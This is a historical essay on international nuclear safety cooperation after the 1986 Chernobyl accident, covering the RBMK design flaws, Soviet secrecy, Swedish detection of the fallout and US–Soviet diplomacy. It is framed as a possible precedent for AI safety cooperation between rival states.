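# International nuclear safety cooperation after Chernobyl, and whether AI safety could be separated from security in the same way

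## Reactor safety, weapons security and the idea of desecuritization

Governments and power companies cooperate internationally on nuclear safety through treaties, technical standards and mutual reviews, which are meant to prevent accidents at nuclear plants and limit the harm when one happens. Much of this cooperation dates from the decade after 26 April 1986, when a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded and fallout drifted across Europe. States signed two conventions on nuclear emergencies that year, plant operators founded a worldwide association in 1989, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. The United States and the Soviet Union helped build the early parts of this system while each kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready for use against the other.

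Governments now see advanced artificial intelligence both as a possible cause of accidents and as a source of national power. Nobody knows whether rivals could share what they learn about preventing the accidents while still competing for that power. The cooperation on reactor safety after Chernobyl looks like a precedent, but its value depends on what exactly changed in 1986, which is less clear than it first appears.

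### Reactors and bombs

Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons both rely on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus of uranium or plutonium, releasing energy and more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. A bomb brings highly concentrated material together so fast that the reaction multiplies through it in around a millionth of a second. A power reactor holds the reaction steady, so that each split leads on average to one more, and uses the heat to make steam.

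Reactor fuel also differs from bomb material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and bomb designers want about 90%. The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry off the heat. It ran on uranium enriched to about 2%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*. Such fuel cannot explode like a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, grades nuclear material by how closely states should guard it. Its 2022 glossary puts two kilograms of plutonium in the strictest category, along with five kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Fresh uranium enriched to less than 10% stays in the lowest category regardless of quantity.

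But the two technologies overlap. A plant that enriches uranium to 2% can, with more work, enrich it to 90%. Any reactor that burns uranium also makes plutonium, and the plutonium is better suited to weapons if the fuel is removed early. A reactor that operators can refuel without shutting it down, such as the RBMK, is therefore also useful for making weapons material. According to the World Nuclear Association, the Soviet plutonium-production reactors at Zheleznogorsk and Seversk resemble the RBMK but have smaller fuel elements and a much lower power density.

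The Soviet civil and military nuclear programmes also shared people. *Nuclear Technopolitics in the Soviet Union and Beyond* (Guth, Lüscher and Richers, 2018) traces the leading figures of the civil programme back to the offices and laboratories of Stalin's bomb project. According to the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl*, the organizations that worked on Soviet weapons also developed the RBMK and brought their secrecy with them. Soviet authorities classified technical information about the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The foundation carries on the legacy of Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident who argued that secrecy was itself a danger, so it has a stake in this reading, but the earlier record supports it. In 1957 a store of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Maiak, a military plant in the Urals. The Soviet press, which readily reported the hazards of American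 and British bomb tests, kept quiet about the explosion for decades.

### The accident of 26 April 1986

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gives a better account of the cause than descriptions from the 1980s, which get part of it wrong. In it, the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) revised its own 1986 report.

The operators of Unit 4 wanted to test whether a turbine that had lost its steam supply could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The plan called for a thermal power of 700 megawatts. The reactor first ran at half power for about eleven hours, which was not planned, and when the operators reduced power further, it fell to 30 megawatts for reasons that remain unclear. By then xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core and suppressing the reaction. To compensate, the operators pulled out almost all the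 control rods, but this raised the power to only 200 megawatts. They went ahead with the test anyway, changing the procedure on the spot.

This was about the worst state they could have chosen, because of how an RBMK behaves when its water boils. In most Western reactors, the cooling water also slows the neutrons so that they can split more uranium, and extra steam therefore damps the reaction. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and the water's main effect on the reaction is to absorb them. When some of the water turns to steam, the reaction speeds up, which makes more steam. Engineers call the bubbles "voids" and the effect a positive void coefficient. The effect was strongest at low power with the rods out. When the test began, the four pumps powered by the turbine slowed down with it, more of the water boiled, and the reaction sped up, producing still more steam.

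The emergency shutdown then probably made things worse. Each control rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When the rod was fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out before the absorbing part arrived, which briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Power rose to around 100 times what the reactor was built for. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels, but many more burst. The pressure lifted the heavy cover plate, which tore the remaining channels apart. Because an RBMK has no Western-style containment building, the core was left open to the air.

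INSAG called the control rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but added that nobody can say for certain what started the surge. A failed pump or a single broken channel could also have started it.

It also shifted some of the blame from the operators to the design of the reactor. In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts said the operators had broken a series of rules, and the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported successive operator blunders that the void effect turned into a catastrophe. Some of those rules turned out not to exist. No regulation forbade running below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had authorized the operators to disconnect the emergency cooling. The operators did break other rules, and INSAG still considered the human factor a major element in the accident, calling their critical actions "most ill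 judged". But the Soviet experts had not mentioned the flaw in the control rods in 1986. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest it in public, and Soviet experts acknowledged it only in 1987.

Soviet engineers had found the flaw in the control rods in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes, but nobody made them. INSAG blamed a weak regulator, pressure to produce electricity and a general lack of "safety culture", a term it had coined after Chernobyl. Secrecy also contributed to the disaster, since an RBMK near Leningrad had suffered a similar accident in 1975 and the staff at Chernobyl never learned its nature or causes. More openness would have removed only some of the causes.

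The repairs were fairly modest, and knowing how they were done would not help anyone build a bomb. Soviet engineers redesigned the control rods, cut their insertion time to 12 seconds, installed 80 to 90 extra absorbers in each core and raised the fuel's enrichment to 2.4%.

### Safety, security and safeguards

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 and began work in 1957. Article II of its Statute (1956) requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance is not used for military purposes. Among other powers, Article III (reproduced on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site) lets it run safeguards and set safety standards.

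For its first decade, the agency put promotion well ahead of control. VCDNP's *Inspectors for Peace* (2023) summarizes a talk by the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who wrote the first independent history of the agency, also titled *Inspectors for Peace* (2022). She described how the inspectors began as a small team that checked only the items named in a supply agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 widened their task, and the agency now checks all the nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons that have joined the treaty. Safety had a weaker standing than promotion or control. In *Roundtable Review 15-24*, a set of historians' reviews of Roehrlich's book, Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024) recount that the agency intended to set binding safety rules but struggled to do so because governments regarded health and safety as their own business.

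Four terms need keeping apart.

- **Nuclear safety** means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting their consequences.
- **Nuclear security** means protecting nuclear material and facilities against theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts.
- **Safeguards** are the measures by which the IAEA verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
- **Weapons security**, which is not an IAEA term, stands here for the contest between states over nuclear arsenals, with the secrecy and control that surround them.

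The IAEA acknowledges that there is no exact boundary between safety and nuclear security. Reactor fences and emergency plans, for example, serve both. The agency separates both much more clearly from weapons issues, and neither its safety standards nor its security guidance covers protecting nuclear material for the sake of non-proliferation. So when people credit the nuclear field with separating safety from security, they mean separating it from weapons security. Reactor safety and the guarding of reactors have always overlapped, and on the whole this has done little harm.

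### Securitization and its reverse

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the central text of the Copenhagen School and describes how an issue becomes a matter of security. In its scheme, some issues lie outside politics because no government takes an interest in them. Others are political, and governments handle them with budgets, laws and public argument. An issue is securitized when someone in authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state, and the relevant audience agrees that it justifies measures outside the normal rules. Until the audience agrees, the issue has not been securitized and there is only an attempt. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road deaths, which far outnumber deaths from terrorism every year but have not led governments to suspend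 civil rights, as terrorism has.

Desecuritization, the opposite of securitization, moves an issue "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining processes" of politics, a phrase Baele and Thomson quote in *Securitization Theory*. Wæver was working on the idea in 1989 with Cold War Europe in mind. He thought desecuritization was generally an improvement, because leaders who invoke security can avoid debate. Some critics reply that a danger as grave as climate change deserves emergency treatment. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* adds another possibility, that governments treat an issue as a risk to manage over the long term rather than a threat to defeat.

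The 1998 version of the theory does not fit Soviet reactors well. No Soviet leader had to persuade an audience that accident reports endangered the state, because secrecy was already built into the institutions. Baele and Thomson describe how later scholars widened the theory to cover such cases, where specialist bodies and everyday practices put an issue under security rules without anyone making a speech. By this wider definition, Soviet reactor safety does look securitized.

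### Had reactor safety ever been fully inside?

If reactor safety had been securitized before 1986, the cooperation that followed was desecuritization in the full sense, because the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, handed engineers and diplomats a matter that the Soviets had run under weapons secrecy. The silence over Maiak and the classified files on Three Mile Island support this interpretation.

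East and West did, however, cooperate on civil nuclear research well before Chernobyl. Guth and colleagues describe Soviet nuclear scientists meeting their Western peers from 1955 onward, first at a United Nations conference in Geneva and then through the IAEA. In the 1960s and 1970s, both the United States and France worked closely with the Soviet Union on civil nuclear research. This work included fast breeder reactors, which are relevant to weapons because they can produce more plutonium than they consume. Shevchenko, a Soviet city on the Caspian Sea with a sealed-off nuclear complex, became a centre for such exchanges. According to Roehrlich's account to the VCDNP, the negotiations to found the IAEA, held in the years of the Hungarian and Suez crises, caused sharper disputes between rich and poor countries than between East and West.

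Roehrlich's own explanation is that everyone agreed to call the work technical. In a line that Rentetzi and colleagues quote, she calls this "a myth that everybody knew was a myth", and she says the IAEA needed it to function. Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, is more critical. He argues that the technical label helped to shield the great powers and, after Chernobyl, led the agency to accept Soviet silence when it should have held Moscow to account. Toshihiro Higuchi, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, goes further and concludes that the accident "hardly changed" the IAEA's role in nuclear safety, because few states would submit their reactors to its review. That is a strong claim, given that three conventions were adopted in this period.

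Reactor technology was probably never treated entirely as a security matter, but Soviet information about accidents was. Moscow was willing to build a breeder reactor in cooperation with foreigners while concealing what had gone wrong at its own plants. If so, the change after 1986 was narrower than the word "desecuritization" suggests, because scientists and reactor designs had already been crossing the border for thirty years and only reports of failures were new. Chernobyl would then be a weaker precedent for any technology whose makers do not have a similar habit of exchange, or are losing it.

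## Fallout across borders as a shared vulnerability

A nuclear plant stays in one country, unlike a ship or an aircraft. The overview in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and International Atomic Energy Agency, 2006) gives this as the reason few binding international rules covered reactor safety before 1986, although shipping and aviation had long had them. Governments could reasonably treat a plant as its owner's business. That became much harder after Chernobyl, because a good part of the radioactive material from the core fell in other countries.

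### From the core to the rain

The open core gave off radioactive material for about ten days. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl: Assessment of Radiological and Health Impact*, the first to escape were noble gases, iodine and some caesium, which all vaporize easily. A second large release came between the seventh and tenth days, when the melting core was very hot. Then the releases dropped sharply, possibly because the melt had broken through the shield beneath it and cooled.

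Two substances mattered most for people's health. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days. It settles on grass, passes into cows' milk within about a day and collects in the thyroid gland, so the danger is greatest in the first weeks and for children. Caesium-137 takes thirty years to lose half its radioactivity and keeps circulating through soil, plants and grazing animals. The best estimates come from the United Nations committee on radiation, in UNSCEAR's *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011): about 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131, which was more than half of what the core held, and about 85 petabecquerels of caesium-137. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a petabecquerel is a million billion becquerels.)

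Heavy particles of fuel fell within a few tens of kilometres of the reactor. Iodine travelled partly as a gas and caesium on very fine dust, and both could stay in the air for thousands of kilometres. The wind blew first to the west and north, and later in every direction. How much reached the ground depended mostly on rain, so a district where it rained as the cloud passed could be badly contaminated while a nearby one got very little.

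About 40 of the 85 petabecquerels of caesium came down in the Soviet Union. By subtraction, a little over half came down elsewhere, on land or at sea. This share is approximate because both figures are estimates. In 1988 UNSCEAR estimated that 70 petabecquerels had escaped and 31 had landed in the Soviet Union (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022), which gives nearly the same share. The caesium that fell abroad was spread much more thinly. About 150,000 square kilometres of the Soviet Union exceeded the Soviet threshold for contaminated land, 37,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, compared with 45,000 square kilometres in the rest of Europe.

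### Forsmark, 28 April

The cloud reached Sweden on Sunday 27 April, and some of the country's permanent radiation monitors registered it that day, but the authorities heard nothing until the next morning. According to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*, at about half past seven detectors at the Forsmark nuclear power plant, north of Stockholm, detected radiation on an employee's shoes. The managers could not find the source, so they suspected a leak at their own plant and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away.

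The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection described the next few hours in *Chernobyl - its impact on Sweden* (1986). It heard from Forsmark at about ten o'clock. Soon afterwards a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast reported abnormal levels too, and Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had the same problem. At 12.15 the news reached the National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of very sensitive air samplers for checking that states were keeping to nuclear test bans. Its staff analysed the latest filter from Stockholm and could tell from the proportions of different substances that a reactor had had an accident. (Caesium-134, for instance, builds up in reactor fuel over months but hardly forms in a bomb, and the air near Stockholm held about half as much of it as of caesium-137.)

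Weather data showed that the air had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about one o'clock the researchers had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. That afternoon air force jets collected samples over the Baltic, partly to exclude the remote possibility that a reactor-powered satellite had fallen to earth. Moscow announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

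The Swedes detected a civil accident this quickly largely because the arms race had led them to monitor fallout from weapons. They had built the air samplers to catch bomb tests, and their permanent monitors dated from the fallout scares around 1960. Other countries were less ready. Norway had no working plan for a nuclear emergency and was slow to survey its own fallout.

### Sheep, reindeer and milk

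British authorities restricted more than 4 million sheep on 9,800 farms, mostly in the uplands. *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012) explains the system they settled on. Before a sheep could leave a restricted area, officials measured the caesium in the live animal. If they found more than 1,000 becquerels per kilogram, they marked the sheep with indelible paint, and nobody could slaughter it for at least three months, while it grazed on cleaner pasture. Northern Ireland lifted its last controls in 2000 and Scotland in 2010, but 335 farms in Wales and England still had them in 2012. Those controls ended that June, after 26 years. By then the risk to consumers was very low, but some Welsh farmers objected to lifting the controls because they feared for the reputation of their lamb.

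The Norwegian controls lasted even longer. In winter reindeer eat mainly lichen, which absorbs fallout directly. Tomkiv, Oughton and Skuterud (2026), in *The co-expertise experience in Norway after the Chornobyl accident*, report levels in reindeer of up to 90,000 becquerels per kilogram in July 1986, when the legal limit was 600, and a peak of 150,000 the following winter. Norway banned reindeer meat from the centre and south of the country. Herders slaughtered their animals as usual and the authorities condemned the carcasses. In November 1986 the government raised the limit for reindeer to 6,000, because the old one would have meant discarding 85% of national production. Komperød, Østmo and colleagues (2026), in *Radioaktivitet i norsk mat*, report that the limits on caesium in food stayed in force until 1 January 2025 and that the contamination has lasted longer than experts first assumed.

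The health effects abroad were much smaller than readers might infer from these numbers. UNSCEAR estimates that people in the rest of Europe received an average of 0.3 millisieverts over twenty years, compared with about 50 from natural background radiation. For most of them, the harm was expense, disruption and worry. The South Sámi, a small minority, lost more. About 350 of them were directly affected in Norway. Their diet, crafts and much of their identity depended on reindeer, and meat from the north did not replace the blood, organs and hides they also used.

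Early warning helped countries limit exposure to radioactive iodine. Many European governments took fresh milk off the market or changed how farmers fed their cows, and Poland quickly handed out protective iodine. UNSCEAR credits these measures with cutting thyroid doses in those countries to negligible levels. Soviet secrecy probably hurt the country's own citizens most. Timely advice was lacking there, particularly for families who kept a cow or two, and many children received high doses.

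### Why the Soviet Union paid nothing

No government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union, and the countries affected by the fallout paid their own costs. Sweden's government promised early on to compensate people for their losses, Norway paid its herders, and British farmers got £1.30 for each sheep monitored, a rate that did not change in 26 years.

Countries affected by the fallout had little legal basis for claiming compensation from the Soviet Union. It had joined neither of the two treaties on nuclear liability, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, both of which made the plant's operator liable and allowed states to cap that liability. Claimants could still invoke the general principle that a state must not let activities on its territory seriously damage others. But they would probably have had to show that the Soviet Union had failed to take proper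 care, and then find a court to hear the case. The International Court of Justice needs the consent of both sides, and the Soviet Union had not given it.

The losses were also open to dispute. Most came from precautions, and governments had set very different limits for the same substance. Sweden allowed 300 becquerels per kilogram in reindeer meat, while Norway came to allow twenty times as much, so Moscow could have blamed a Swedish herder's loss on the Swedish limit. Even the British limit never separated safe meat from unsafe meat, as Wearne points out. Governments with reactors of their own (Sweden had twelve) may also not have wanted a precedent that could one day apply to them.

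Without compensation, a neighbouring state's only real protection was to prevent the next accident, so it had a strong reason to care how other states ran their plants. The owner of a dangerous reactor had less incentive to make it safer, because it would not have to pay for the damage abroad. The Soviet government had plenty of other reasons to want safer reactors, since nearly half of the caesium fell on Soviet territory and people there received by far the highest doses.

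### A test with four parts

Four features of the accident forced other states to pay attention to Soviet reactor safety and kept Moscow from denying the problem. They also provide a test of whether another technology creates the same kind of vulnerability.

1. **The harm crosses borders physically.** Wind and rain carried the fallout, and no government could keep it out.
2. **Outsiders can detect it.** The Swedes needed no Soviet help to find out that something had happened.
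3. **Outsiders can trace it to its source.** Within hours they knew that it was a reactor and roughly where it was.
4. **Many states are exposed.** Fallout reached most of Europe, and since many of those states ran reactors, each could be the source next time.

The second and third features mattered most for secrecy. Moscow had been able to hide the Maiak explosion partly because the fallout came down inside the Soviet Union. If the Swedes had measured the radiation in 1986 but could not tell where it came from, Moscow could probably have put off admitting the accident for longer than an evening.

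The vulnerability was shared because other countries had reactors too. If the Soviet Union had been the only country with reactors, its neighbours would have been victims with a grievance, and it would have had nothing to gain from reactor safety abroad.

All four are matters of degree. The Swedish analysis narrowed the source to five possible sites, and it worked partly because the researchers already knew where the Soviet reactors were.

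### Unequal exposure and the second channel

Exposure was very uneven. People evacuated from around the plant received an average thyroid dose of about 490 milligrays, compared with 1.3 in the rest of Europe. Even within Sweden, deposits around Gävle and Sundsvall were more than 100 times the average left by all past weapons tests, while the far north received very little. UNSCEAR reports nothing specific to the United States, only that trace amounts could be measured in essentially every country of the northern hemisphere.

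Fallout alone does not easily explain why the United States helped build the arrangements that followed Chernobyl, because the country was hardly exposed under the four-part test. Fear of a worse accident might explain some of its interest, but a release from a Soviet reactor would have had to cross an ocean or most of Asia to do serious harm there.

An accident can also affect other countries through public opinion, even without fallout. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not contaminate Sweden, but a year later Swedes voted in a referendum on nuclear power in which all three options involved phasing it out. In November 1987, after Chernobyl, more than 70% of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three referendum questions, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990. Sweden's tourist trade also suffered in 1986, when exaggerated reports of radiation kept foreign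 visitors away.

The strength of this effect is hard to judge. American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of 1978, before either accident, largely because of rising costs and weaker demand for electricity. France kept building reactors after 1986. So the votes show that an accident abroad can end a nuclear programme, at least one that is small or already contested, but not that Chernobyl caused the industry's general decline.

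The United States had around a hundred reactors in operation, more than any other country. Its operators had good reason to worry about how plants were run in Ukraine, because an accident there could damage their industry's reputation whether or not fallout reached the United States. But a threat to reputation is a less reliable incentive to improve safety than fallout is, because operators can respond either by making everyone's reactors safer or by telling voters that their own have a different and better design, which was largely true of American reactors.

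## Why Moscow and Washington accepted cooperation, 1986 to 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union both backed a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents within weeks of the Chernobyl explosion, although very little of the fallout reached the United States and the Soviet Union had hidden its own accidents for decades. Declassified records from the two capitals show fairly well what the leaders knew, feared and hoped to gain. It is harder to tell from these records why the leaders agreed, because several good reasons to do so emerged within the same few months.

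### From silence to a speech

The early Soviet silence was partly due to ignorance. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes the first official report to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. According to that report, the fire was out by 3:30 a.m., water was cooling the core and the nearby town did not need to be evacuated. Two days later, the party secretary for energy still maintained that the staff had followed the regulations, according to the working record translated as *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (National Security Archive, 1986). Mikhail Gorbachev, party leader since March 1985, wanted to inform the Soviet public before informing the allied countries that bought Soviet reactors. Moscow made a short announcement that evening, but the Swedes had already narrowed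 down the source, so it is hard to know whether Moscow would have made the announcement without them.

By 29 April Soviet leaders knew how bad the accident was. *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*, written by one of them (Vorotnikov, 1986), records that the reactor was "practically destroyed" and that the cloud was spreading. From then on the silence was deliberate. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament, copied the secret minutes of the Politburo's Chernobyl group in 1991, and her essay in the National Security Archive collection quotes them. On 6 May the group counted 3,454 people in hospital, 367 of them with radiation sickness. Three days later Soviet officials told the IAEA that 204 people were affected. Some of the 367 diagnoses were probably provisional, but nobody abroad heard of the larger number. On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted radiation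 dose for the population tenfold.

Secrecy also made the truth hard to believe. When Moscow announced that two people had died, an American intelligence memo called the figure "preposterous", although it was correct for the first day.

In a statement from their Tokyo summit on 5 May, the leaders of the G7 industrial democracies offered sympathy and help, asked for information about the cause of the accident, and urged governments to go beyond the IAEA's existing guidelines and draw up a convention on reporting accidents. They also affirmed that nuclear power, properly managed, would continue to spread.

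Hans Blix, the Swedish lawyer and diplomat who headed the IAEA, arrived in Moscow the same day at the Soviet government's invitation. American diplomats reported on the visit in cables held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Accident* files. Blix's party met ministers and flew by helicopter to within 800 metres of the wrecked reactor. The Soviet Union agreed to send the agency daily radiation readings from a station about 60 kilometres from the plant and from six more along its western border. It also agreed that once its experts had analysed the accident, they would explain it to foreign specialists.

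The first Soviet radiation reading reached Vienna by telex in time for Blix's press conference on 9 May. It was 0.33 milliroentgens an hour, twice the figure in the agency's own summary for the edge of the evacuated zone, even though that edge was closer to the plant. When a reporter raised the discrepancy, Morris Rosen, the agency's head of nuclear safety, answered that nobody could compare readings from different places and conditions. Blix declined to publish the daily figures, which would go only to governments and radiation authorities. Still, the Soviet government was now giving out measurements from its own territory every day, although, as Blix pointed out, the guidelines on the subject were not binding.

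Gorbachev first spoke to the public about the accident on 14 May, eighteen days after it happened. The speech contained four proposals:

- an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, including prompt notice of accidents and help for the country affected;
- a special conference in Vienna;
- a bigger role and more resources for the IAEA;
- more involvement by the United Nations and its health and environment bodies.

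Gorbachev also accused Western governments and media of running an anti-Soviet campaign. He extended a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests until 6 August and offered to meet President Reagan to discuss a test ban.

The American embassy sent its assessment the next day. According to another folder in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Accident* series, the diplomats thought that much of the plan came from Western governments and Blix's talks, and that Gorbachev made the ideas "more palatable internally" by presenting them as Soviet. They also observed that the measures would mostly correct the Soviet Union's own mistakes. They do not seem to have regarded either point as a reason to refuse.

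### The American reply

In a statement the same day, 14 May, the White House replied that Gorbachev's suggestions "deserve the most serious consideration" and that Washington strongly supported more work on plant safety and prompt reporting. It then rejected the charges against the West at some length, and turned to arms reductions and the next summit.

The drafts in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder show how the tone developed. One called Gorbachev's attacks "ill-considered and baseless" and noted that the safety proposals closely resembled those from Tokyo. The published version said instead that Gorbachev had "obviously been misinformed", and it did not claim credit for the proposals. Gorbachev had also alleged that American authorities hid the facts about Three Mile Island for more than a week. One official suggested refuting this with a fact sheet, adding that "we have Gorbachev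 cold on this one". A draft editorial for the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, argued that the public had been told everything known within five hours. The administration was willing to criticize Gorbachev, but it kept that separate from the question of whether to cooperate.

Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, had given similar advice in a memo that the National Security Archive summarizes. He called the Soviet handling of the accident a "PR fiasco" that would make Moscow "testy". He warned that exploiting it too far could backfire with the European public and corner Gorbachev in further negotiations, though he thought there were ways to "capitalize on this indirectly". He also predicted a surge of anti-nuclear feeling unless Washington moved quickly to lead public opinion.

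The memo was mainly about arms control, so that last point may not show that the White House wanted to protect the nuclear industry. In 1986 much of the anti-nuclear feeling in Europe was directed at American missiles, and Matlock may have had those in mind at least as much as power stations. The clearest motive is the wish to keep Gorbachev talking about weapons. On 14 May each government mentioned Chernobyl and arms together, but neither made safety talks conditional on progress on testing or missiles.

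Cooperation also required very little of Washington. By its own account, the United States would have handled Three Mile Island no differently under the proposed reporting rules. Western governments were less willing to give the IAEA more money. The agency's board set up the follow-up work at a special session on 21 May and limited the budget in the same decision.

### The Politburo on 3 July

Notes by Gorbachev's foreign policy aide, Chernyaev (1986), in *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*, put lost production from Chernobyl at 1.8 billion roubles and spending on the site at about two billion. Gorbachev said that one or two more such accidents would be worse than a total nuclear war. He also told the Politburo to be honest with the leaders of the allied countries, and not just repeat what Soviet newspapers had written, because those countries were building plants to Soviet designs.

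On 3 July the Politburo heard the findings of the government's commission of inquiry. According to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), a partial working record, the commission's chairman, Boris Shcherbina, put the operators' mistakes first but also described serious design flaws. The void effect was twice as strong as the designers had projected, and the control rods could add to it. Experts advising the commission had concluded that the RBMK would be "ostracized" if it ever underwent an international inspection. Shcherbina recommended that the country build no RBMKs beyond the six already under construction.

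The discussion that followed was mostly a domestic dispute, although the word "ostracized" on its own suggests a government about to keep the inspectors out. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran the weapons programme and had also been responsible for the RBMK's design. Its officials insisted that the reactor was safe if the operators obeyed the rules. Gorbachev retorted that the ministry had escaped scientific, state and party control for thirty years. Dolgikh, the party secretary for energy, complained of its "super-secretiveness". For Gorbachev, secrecy about reactors was partly a domestic problem, because it protected a powerful ministry from the party leadership as well as from foreigners.

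*Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) gives the fullest account of what was said about openness abroad. The energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, pointed out that foreign specialists had evidently modelled the accident already, and asked whether the government should "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev objected that the draft resolution had nothing on the international side, and wanted it to promise honest information to the allies, the IAEA and the world. "Whatever is not a specifically military issue should not be kept secret," he said, adding that secrecy would be "to our own detriment" and that openness would be a great victory. One reason given for openness was that the West already knew the facts.

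These remarks come from the notes of one aide, who sympathized with reform, and the working record is incomplete, but they fit what the government did next. They also show the limits of openness. At the same meeting, a KGB general mentioned a contaminated lake near Chelyabinsk, almost certainly the one where the Maiak weapons plant dumped its waste, and warned that a tornado there would be a tragedy for the whole region. The defence minister reported bad radiation conditions on submarines and poor storage of nuclear warheads. All of this concerned safety, and some of it sounded urgent, but it stayed secret because it was "specifically military".

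The Soviet leadership also withheld some information about the civil side from the public. Gorbachev told his colleagues not to rush to publish anything about the session. The Politburo's statement later that month blamed gross breaches of the rules by staff. Papers Past's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*, a press report from the time, cites a Soviet expert as saying that the country would keep building such reactors. Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, the second volume of the archive's collection, concludes that the leadership knew by July that the design was at fault.

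### Vienna, August 1986

The meeting Blix had arranged took place at the IAEA from 25 to 29 August. Valery Legasov led the Soviet delegation and spoke for about five hours. He was a chemist at the Kurchatov Institute, which had been scientific adviser to the RBMK project. The Soviet experts took several hundred foreign specialists through the failed test step by step. They listed the rules the operators had broken, acknowledged the void effect, estimated how much of each radioactive substance had escaped, reported on the patients and described the planned repairs. They disclosed far more than most of the audience had expected.

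The Soviet delegates left out the flaw in the control rods. They almost certainly knew about it, because Shcherbina had described it to the Politburo in July, less than eight weeks earlier, at a session where Legasov also spoke. The available records do not show who decided to omit it, but the likely motive was to keep similar reactors running. A regulator told the July session that about 40% of the country's nuclear plants used this type of reactor, and Dolgikh thought that rebuilding them thoroughly would make them uneconomical. If the operators had caused the accident, better discipline and modest repairs could keep the other reactors in service. But foreign governments might well have demanded that Moscow close them all if they had learned that the shutdown system itself had helped to blow up the reactor.

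The IAEA's safety advisers based their 1986 report on what the Soviet delegation told them and corrected it only in 1992, after Soviet specialists had reinvestigated the accident. Reyes is right that the agency accepted the Soviet account too readily, but it had no power to inspect the plant or question the staff, and Moscow might have stopped sharing information if the report had been more skeptical.

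The omission probably did little damage to safety outside the Soviet Union, since no other country ran RBMKs. Soviet engineers were already dealing with the problem, and one of the first measures on the commission's list was to keep the rods permanently inserted 1.2 metres deep. The omission mainly harmed neighbouring governments, which could not properly judge how dangerous the remaining reactors were.

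Meanwhile, diplomats in Vienna were turning the proposals into two treaties, one on notification and one on assistance. The Dutch ambassador Lodewijk van Gorkom, who chaired the drafting, recalls in the IAEA's *Personal Reflections* (1997) that the group finished in three weeks and that the Soviet delegate, Oleg Khlestov, was decisive in the last hours. But by the time governments met in September to adopt the texts, much of the momentum had gone. Several proposed binding rules on how to run reactors safely, but the states with the largest nuclear programmes insisted that this was a national matter. Two years later, the United States and France would not sponsor even a modest Dutch resolution unless it gave safety "emphasis" rather than "priority". So Moscow and Washington accepted duties to report and to help, but were much less willing to accept outside rules on how they ran their plants.

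### Two years to a bilateral agreement

Direct American–Soviet exchanges on reactors had always depended on the state of relations between the two countries. A high-level American visit planned for 1962 fell through after the Berlin Wall crisis. Exchanges grew during the détente of the early 1970s, under agreements signed in 1973, and stopped when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, by the historian of the American reactor regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), dates the resumption of talks to the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, five months before Chernobyl.

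The Chernobyl accident helped bring about cooperation, but not immediately. After good meetings with American experts in 1986, the Soviet official Andranik Petrosyants hoped that the two sides had "broken the ice of mistrust". In March 1987 a team led by NRC commissioner Frederick Bernthal toured Soviet facilities, including two undamaged reactors at Chernobyl. The team found that the Soviet experts were not eager to discuss formal cooperation and would agree only to more talks.

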